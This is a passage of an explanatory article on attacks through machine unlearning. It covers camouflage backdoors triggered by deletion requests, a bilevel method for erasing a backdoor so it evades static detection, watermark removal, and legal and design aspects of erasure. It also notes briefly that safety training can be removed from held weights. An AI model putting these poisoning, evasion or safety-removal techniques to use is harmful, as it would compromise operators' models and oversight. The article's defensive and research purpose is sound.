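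Ownership checks would prevent some false removals. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (2026) considers a system where participants send summary totals of their data, and the server uses them to compute the model's last layer by ridge regression, a form of least squares with a penalty on large weights. As with Cao and Yang's stored counts, deletion is exact only if the participant contributed the deleted data. Checking this stops participants from inventing data or replaying someone else's messages. But a participant can still add valid data and learn about another participant's deletion from how the model changes. To prevent that, the server must publish less information, for instance by sending out new models less often or adding noise.

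An attacker can also do harm by requesting a genuine removal. *BadFU* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the attack with camouflage samples to federated learning. One of five participants trains on both poison and camouflage samples, then withdraws the camouflage. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate rose from 21.6% to 99.3% after retraining and to 90.8% after unlearning with FedEraser. SIFU's certificate did not prevent the attack, and the rate reached 85.6% in a similar test.

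Taking the median of the updates lowered the attack's success rate before the removal to 6.6%, which helped the attacker hide the backdoor, but the rate still rose to 96.3% afterwards. A deletion by an honest participant didn't activate the backdoor. Lu and colleagues assume that the attacker holds most of the data for the target class, which is plausible for a specialist hospital in a group of five but less so for one phone among thousands.

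### A backdoor that the attacker can erase

*Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses a deletion to switch a backdoor off, whereas camouflage attacks use one to switch it on. The attacker can therefore exploit a model and then have the operator remove the evidence. The attacker contributes poisoned images and later requests the deletion of some of them. The attacker doesn't need access to the operator's weights, but rehearses both the poisoning and the unlearning on a substitute model.

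The poisoned images all belong to the target class and keep their correct labels, so neither the contribution nor the deletion request includes an obviously false label. A small neural network, the generator $G$, adds a faint, blurred pattern to each image. The attacker trains it to solve a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another:

$$\min_G \; L_{\text{attack}}(\theta_b) + L_{\text{erase}}(\theta_u) + 0.8\, L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_c) + 0.02\, L_{\text{visible}}$$

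$$\text{where} \quad \theta_b = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta; D_b), \qquad \theta_u = U(\theta_b, D_f)$$

Here $D_b$ is the training set with the poison, $\theta_b$ are the weights after training on it, and $\theta_u$ are the weights after the unlearning method $U$ has removed the forget set $D_f$. The terms have the following purposes:

- $L_{\text{attack}}$ is low when the backdoored model gives every image with the pattern the attacker's label.
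- $L_{\text{erase}}$ is low when the unlearned model gives those images their correct labels.
- $L_{\text{clean}}$ is low when a model that never saw the poison ($\theta_c$) also gives the correct labels, so the pattern doesn't simply fool any model.
- $L_{\text{visible}}$ is low when the pattern is faint.

Every change to the generator changes the poison and therefore both models. The attacker alternates between training the models with the generator fixed and adjusting the generator with the models fixed.

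The first two aims conflict, because a pattern the model learns strongly is harder to forget. Song and colleagues measured the cosine between the attack and erasure gradients at about −0.65, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. They reduced the conflict by using the same poisoned images throughout and subtracting part of the erasure gradient that opposed the attack gradient. This raised the cosine to about −0.35.

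Without these two measures, the backdoor still worked on 68.6% of images after unlearning, compared with 25.1% with them. When the erasure term was left out, the figure was 32.5%, so including the term without resolving the conflict was worse than omitting it.

### What remains after the erasure

In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned 5% of the training set, which for CIFAR-10 is about 2,500 images, or half of the target class. The deletion request covered only 250 of them. The operator used either a first-order update, which takes a few gradient steps, or UnrollSGD, a more thorough method that works through several training steps. The table gives the attack success rate, with the model's accuracy in brackets.

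| Images | Method the attacker rehearsed | Before erasure | After a first-order update | After UnrollSGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | First-order | 98.4% (94.3%) | 25.1% (90.1%) | 4.4% (82.9%) |
| CIFAR-10 | UnrollSGD | 97.3% (94.2%) | 12.9% (91.0%) | 0.1% (83.3%) |
| Ten ImageNet classes | First-order | 79.3% (85.9%) | 13.7% (78.3%) | 0% (71.7%) |
| Ten ImageNet classes | UnrollSGD | 85.2% (85.1%) | 16.9% (78.9%) | 7.0% (72.4%) |

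The most complete erasures lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 points. An operator who sees accuracy fall from 94% to 83% after deleting half a percent of the data will probably investigate, and may restore the previous version, which still contains the backdoor. Part of the erasure also comes from the harshness of the unlearning rather than the design of the trigger. UnrollSGD reduced the success rate of COMBAT, an existing backdoor attack without an erasure term, from 98.5% to 17.6%, with a similar loss of accuracy.

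Exact unlearning would probably not erase the backdoor, because about 2,250 poisoned images would remain, or 4.5% of the data. In Song and colleagues' tests, poisoning 3% of the data gave a success rate of 89.9%. The attack therefore works only because approximate methods remove more than the deleted images contributed. The attacker could instead ask for all 2,500 images to be deleted, but such a large request might attract attention.

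Poisoning less of the data makes the traces easier to remove but weakens the attack. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the success rate was 69.7% before erasure and 5.3% after a first-order update.

### What an investigator could still find

Song and colleagues argue that a revoked backdoor evades static detection, which searches a finished model for signs of a trigger, and that defenders would have to monitor the model continuously and audit its logs. The first claim is plausible, since scanners also missed camouflaged backdoors before they were activated. But their evidence that the backdoor was erased is its lower success rate, which doesn't show that the weights contain no trace of it. The retuning attack from the work on BI-BAU, which tries to revive a backdoor after a repair, would be a better test.

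An investigator may also have evidence besides the current model. With a copy of the earlier weights, they could show that the old model gave a disputed wrong answer, then use a method such as Δ-Influence to trace the answer to the poisoned images, most of which are still in the training set. The request log records who asked for the deletion, and comparing the two sets of weights may reveal something about the deleted images.

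An operator therefore has reason to keep dated copies of its models and a record of deletion requests. Keeping the copies conflicts with the purpose of deletion, because the old weights still contain the influence of every record that people have since withdrawn. One compromise would be to seal the old copies and keep them for a fixed period, but an attacker could wait until the period ends.

### Watermarks and other protections in the weights

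An attacker who holds a model's weights can run unlearning directly, without sending a deletion request or relying on a server to carry it out. One reason to do this to a copied model is to remove its watermark. Some watermarks work like harmless backdoors. The owner trains the model to give secret answers to secret inputs, and later uses them to prove that a copy is theirs. A thief who wants to remove such a watermark doesn't know the secret inputs, but can try the same methods as someone who suspects a backdoor and doesn't know its trigger.

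Unlearning can remove a watermark from a model. In an early version of Rachapudi and colleagues' BackFlush, gradient ascent destroyed a watermark as a side effect. They were trying to preserve the mark, so the result doesn't show how reliably a thief could remove one on purpose while keeping the model useful.

The thief would also need to remove the watermark more thoroughly than the usual measure of backdoor success suggests. Suppose an owner has 100 secret inputs, each with a secret label chosen at random from ten. An unrelated model would match about 10 of the labels. If unlearning reduced the stolen model's matches from 100 to 30, most of the watermark would be gone, but the owner could still prove the theft, because the probability of 30 or more matches by chance is below one in ten million.

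Someone with the weights can also remove the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

### Rivals and states

To sabotage an opponent's model by unlearning, a company or state would have to change the model that the opponent uses. Stealing the weights isn't enough, because editing a stolen copy leaves the original unchanged. The saboteur would need to take part in the training, exploit deletion requests or break in and replace the weights. Someone who can replace the weights could damage the model in many simpler ways, so unlearning would appeal mainly because it can remove one ability and leave the rest almost intact.

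Researchers have proposed attacks between rivals and demonstrated some of the techniques. Chen and colleagues' scenario involves competing banks. Lu and colleagues imagine a hospital that makes a shared diagnostic model classify the hospital's own marked X-rays as low-risk, to avoid insurance audits or send difficult patients elsewhere. Li and colleagues' proxy attack could make a language model lose its knowledge of a competitor. The researchers ran all these attacks on their own models, and the banks and hospitals are hypothetical.

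Attacks by states are more speculative than attacks by business rivals. Yazdinejad and Fitz-Gerald (2026), in *Does ‘federated unlearning’ in AI improve data privacy*, raise the possibility of a new cybersecurity risk when discussing governments' push for stronger data rights. None of the experiments described here involved a state or documented a real case of anyone using unlearning against an opponent's model.

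## Whether deployed services are open to these attacks

Most attacks through deletion requests work only if the operator changes a model when someone asks. An operator can respond to a request in four main ways:

- filter the model's outputs so that the information no longer appears
- leave the data out of the next training run
- retrain the current model without the data
- edit the current model's weights.

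A filter doesn't change the weights, so a request can't damage the model or activate hidden poison. The other three responses lead to a changed model, either immediately or later.

### What OpenAI does with a request

OpenAI accepts requests to stop personal information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses, including from people without an account. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, applicants must supply the information, links to chats where it appears, their reasons and proof of identity. The company weighs each request based on factors such as the person's role in public life and the accuracy and age of the information, and it may refuse. It doesn't explain whether it carries out requests by filtering responses, retraining the model or editing it.

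A filter seems the most likely answer. ChatGPT can search the web, so even if OpenAI removed a fact completely from the weights, the model could find it online and repeat it. A filter on the finished response would catch the fact wherever it came from.

OpenAI's request form lists "Do not train on my content" and "Remove personal data from ChatGPT responses" as separate options, according to BGR's *Here's How To Delete Your Personal Data From ChatGPT*. The name of the first option suggests that it limits future training rather than changing a model that has already learned from the content.

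OpenAI also tries to keep personal data out of its models in the first place. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* describes excluding websites that mainly collect personal data, removing duplicates, and masking any personal details that remain. Its *Consumer privacy* adds that the models are trained to refuse requests for private information such as addresses. But some training data comes from users, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains, so the same person can contribute data and request a deletion. Whether that person could use the deletion to attack a model depends on how OpenAI handles the request, which outsiders can't tell from these descriptions.

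Even a filter can be abused in a simpler way. Someone could ask OpenAI to hide accurate reports of their own misconduct by claiming that the reports are false. OpenAI says that it can't independently investigate disputed facts and that it judges accuracy from the information submitted with the request.

### What the law requires

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when they withdraw the consent on which the processing relied. Unlawful processing is another ground (Velli, 2024). The right has exceptions, including freedom of expression. The organisation must tell the person within a month what it has done, and can extend this deadline by two months if requests are complex or numerous.

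The article doesn't mention models. If a photo service deletes a customer's pictures from its database, whether it must also remove their influence from a classifier trained on them depends first on whether the classifier still contains personal data. Under Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, a model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract a person's training data from it or obtain the data through queries, using any means reasonably likely to be used. Regulators are to decide this case by case, according to SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* (2024).

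If a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, regulators have several remedies. Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024) lists fines, temporary limits on processing, erasure of some of the data and, if proportionate, deletion of the whole data set or the model. It mentions the possibility of retraining as one factor in judging proportionality, while CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* lists retraining as something a regulator could order. A developer may also be able to make the model anonymous after the unlawful training. Later use of the model then need not be unlawful, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*.

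US regulators have ordered the deletion of whole models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete face-recognition models developed with users' photographs. The Commission had accused the company of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping photographs after people deactivated their accounts. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent. Deleting the whole model avoids any dispute about whether it retains traces of the data, but the developer also loses what the model learned from other data.

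### What remains unsettled about erasure from weights

Developers and regulators may disagree about whether weights contain personal data at all. OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* argues that models "don't store data like a database". This is true, but the Board's test is whether anyone can get the data out, which can be possible even when a model doesn't store data that way. For example, Bertran and colleagues reconstructed deleted records from the weights of simple regression models.

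It is also unclear whether the risk must be insignificant for each person or only on average. Naderloui and colleagues could reliably identify only about 2.5% of the training photographs in their experiment. Whether a regulator would call such a model anonymous might depend on whether it considered the average risk or the risk to that 2.5%.

It is unclear which technical measures count as erasure. A filter leaves the information in the model's weights, approximate unlearning often leaves some of it recoverable, and even exact retraining doesn't affect copies of the old model that people have already downloaded.

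An attacker can exploit this uncertainty. Ye and colleagues' attack uses duplicate records to make an honest operator appear to have ignored a deletion request. A regulator who accepted this false evidence could order an operator that had already complied to retrain or delete its model.

### How NIST classifies unlearning

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks on AI systems and the defences against them, including unlearning. For classifiers and other predictive models, they present unlearning as a possible way to reduce privacy leaks, and say that exact unlearning protects privacy better than approximate methods but takes more computation. For generative models, they present it as a way to limit misuse by removing harmful knowledge, but warn that attackers can extract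 supposedly unlearned data.

Exact unlearning is safer than approximate unlearning against an attacker who sees only the final model, but not always against one who can compare the model before and after unlearning. Bertran and colleagues' attack worked on regression models that had been retrained exactly.

The index of attacks has no class for deletion requests. The nearest class is control of the training data, which Vassilev and colleagues define as inserting or modifying records. This definition omits withdrawing a record, the step that activates hidden poison. The index also includes attacks that waste a system's time and energy, but these work by sending queries to a finished model, whereas the slow-down attack on certified removal uses deletions.

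A security team that used the index as a checklist could therefore test a model for poison, backdoors and privacy leaks without testing what happens after a deletion. Vassilev and colleagues describe their survey as incomplete and plan to update it, so the omission doesn't show that unlearning attacks are harmless.

### One request under two designs

Suppose a photo service has trained a classifier on its customers' pictures and receives 20 deletion requests a day. On 10 January, a customer asks it to delete ten photographs.

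If the service edits its model immediately, the customer uploads the ten photographs, and the service runs gradient ascent on them and deploys the edited model within minutes. If the service retrains quarterly on verified records, it checks the customer's identity and finds the ten photographs stored in the account. On 31 March it retrains from scratch without them or anything else that customers have withdrawn since the last retraining.

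Immediate editing gives an honest customer a quicker but less reliable result, because the edited model may still show signs of having trained on the photographs. With quarterly retraining, the old model stays in use for another 80 days, during which anyone can test whether it was trained on the photographs. After 31 March, the model no longer depends on them.

The two designs also give an observer different versions of the model to compare. If the service edits the model separately for each request, it releases about 1,800 versions in a 90-day quarter, each differing from the last by one customer's deletion. Quarterly retraining produces one new version that combines all 1,800 deletions, which hides each customer better unless an attacker submitted most of the requests.

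The service could add differential privacy to either design, but the usual settings give weak protection. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of the 2020 US Census, which used $\epsilon = 19.61$. That value allows probabilities to differ by a factor of more than 300 million.

If the customer is an attacker, they can alter the ten photographs before uploading them. Under immediate editing, the service would use the altered photographs to edit the model, and *Unlearn and Burn* showed that such a request can destroy most of a classifier's accuracy. The quarterly design uses the request only to find the stored photographs, so the alterations never reach the model.

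Verification doesn't help if the ten photographs are camouflage samples, because the attacker does own them, and exact retraining without them activates the remaining poison. The quarterly design only takes away some of the attacker's control over timing, by forcing a wait until 31 March. If the service publishes its schedule, the attacker can plan around it.

| Attack | Immediate editing | Quarterly retraining on verified records |
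|---|---|---|
| Altering the uploaded data to damage the model | Possible unless the service uses its own copies | Prevented |
| Deleting unaltered records that condense much of the data | Possible | Should do little harm |
| Activating hidden poison | Possible at once | Possible at the next retraining |
| Identifying a deleted record from the current model | Possible if unlearning removes too little or too much | Possible until the next retraining |
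| Comparing versions | Possible for one deletion at a time | Harder, unless the attacker fills the batch |
| Exposing people whose data remains | Possible | Possible, with fewer versions to compare |
| Erasing the attacker's own backdoor | Possible with a small request | Unlikely if most of the poison remains |
| Forcing extra retraining | Prevented if each edit takes a fixed number of steps | Prevented, as the schedule is fixed |

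Quarterly retraining is the safer design for this service. It blocks the easiest way to wreck the model, and the operator can examine one new version thoroughly instead of checking 1,800. Hidden poison remains the main weakness. The operator has to look for it in each retrained model, and no scanner finds every kind.

The delay is the main legal difficulty. A request made just after a retraining waits almost three months for the next one, and three months is the longest the GDPR allows for a reply, with an extension. Within a month, the service can tell the customer that it has deleted the stored photographs and when it will replace the model. It is uncertain whether a regulator would accept the old model's continued use until then.

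The design also depends on affordable retraining, which is realistic for a small classifier but not for a large language model. A language model's developer can leave the data out of the next model and filter the current model's responses in the meantime, but the current model may stay in use for much longer than a quarter.

### Evidence from real incidents

Vassilev and colleagues describe three real cases of poisoning. Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Someone also submitted many similar samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files, so that the service would misclassify it.

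All three systems kept learning from new data after release, and the attackers relied on this. None of them used a deletion request, but a service that edits its model after every deletion gives outsiders a similar opportunity.

Real attackers also tend to use simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study by Apruzzese and co-workers of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 altered to evade it, by methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by calculating the best change. If people who attack unlearning do the same, searches that need a model's gradients may be less of a threat than BAU's attack on a single image, which needs no knowledge of the model.

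An attacker who needs several accounts may also try to defeat identity checks, so an operator can't assume that 12 verified accounts belong to 12 people. The verification service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face-recognition checks in the second half of 2020, including some with masks and deepfakes.

The lack of deletion attacks among these cases is weak evidence that services are safe. If few operators edit their models on request, attackers have had few chances. A successful attack could also go unnoticed, because the deletion request looks like any other and the damage may affect only one image. An operator who noticed a wrong answer might mistake it for an ordinary error.
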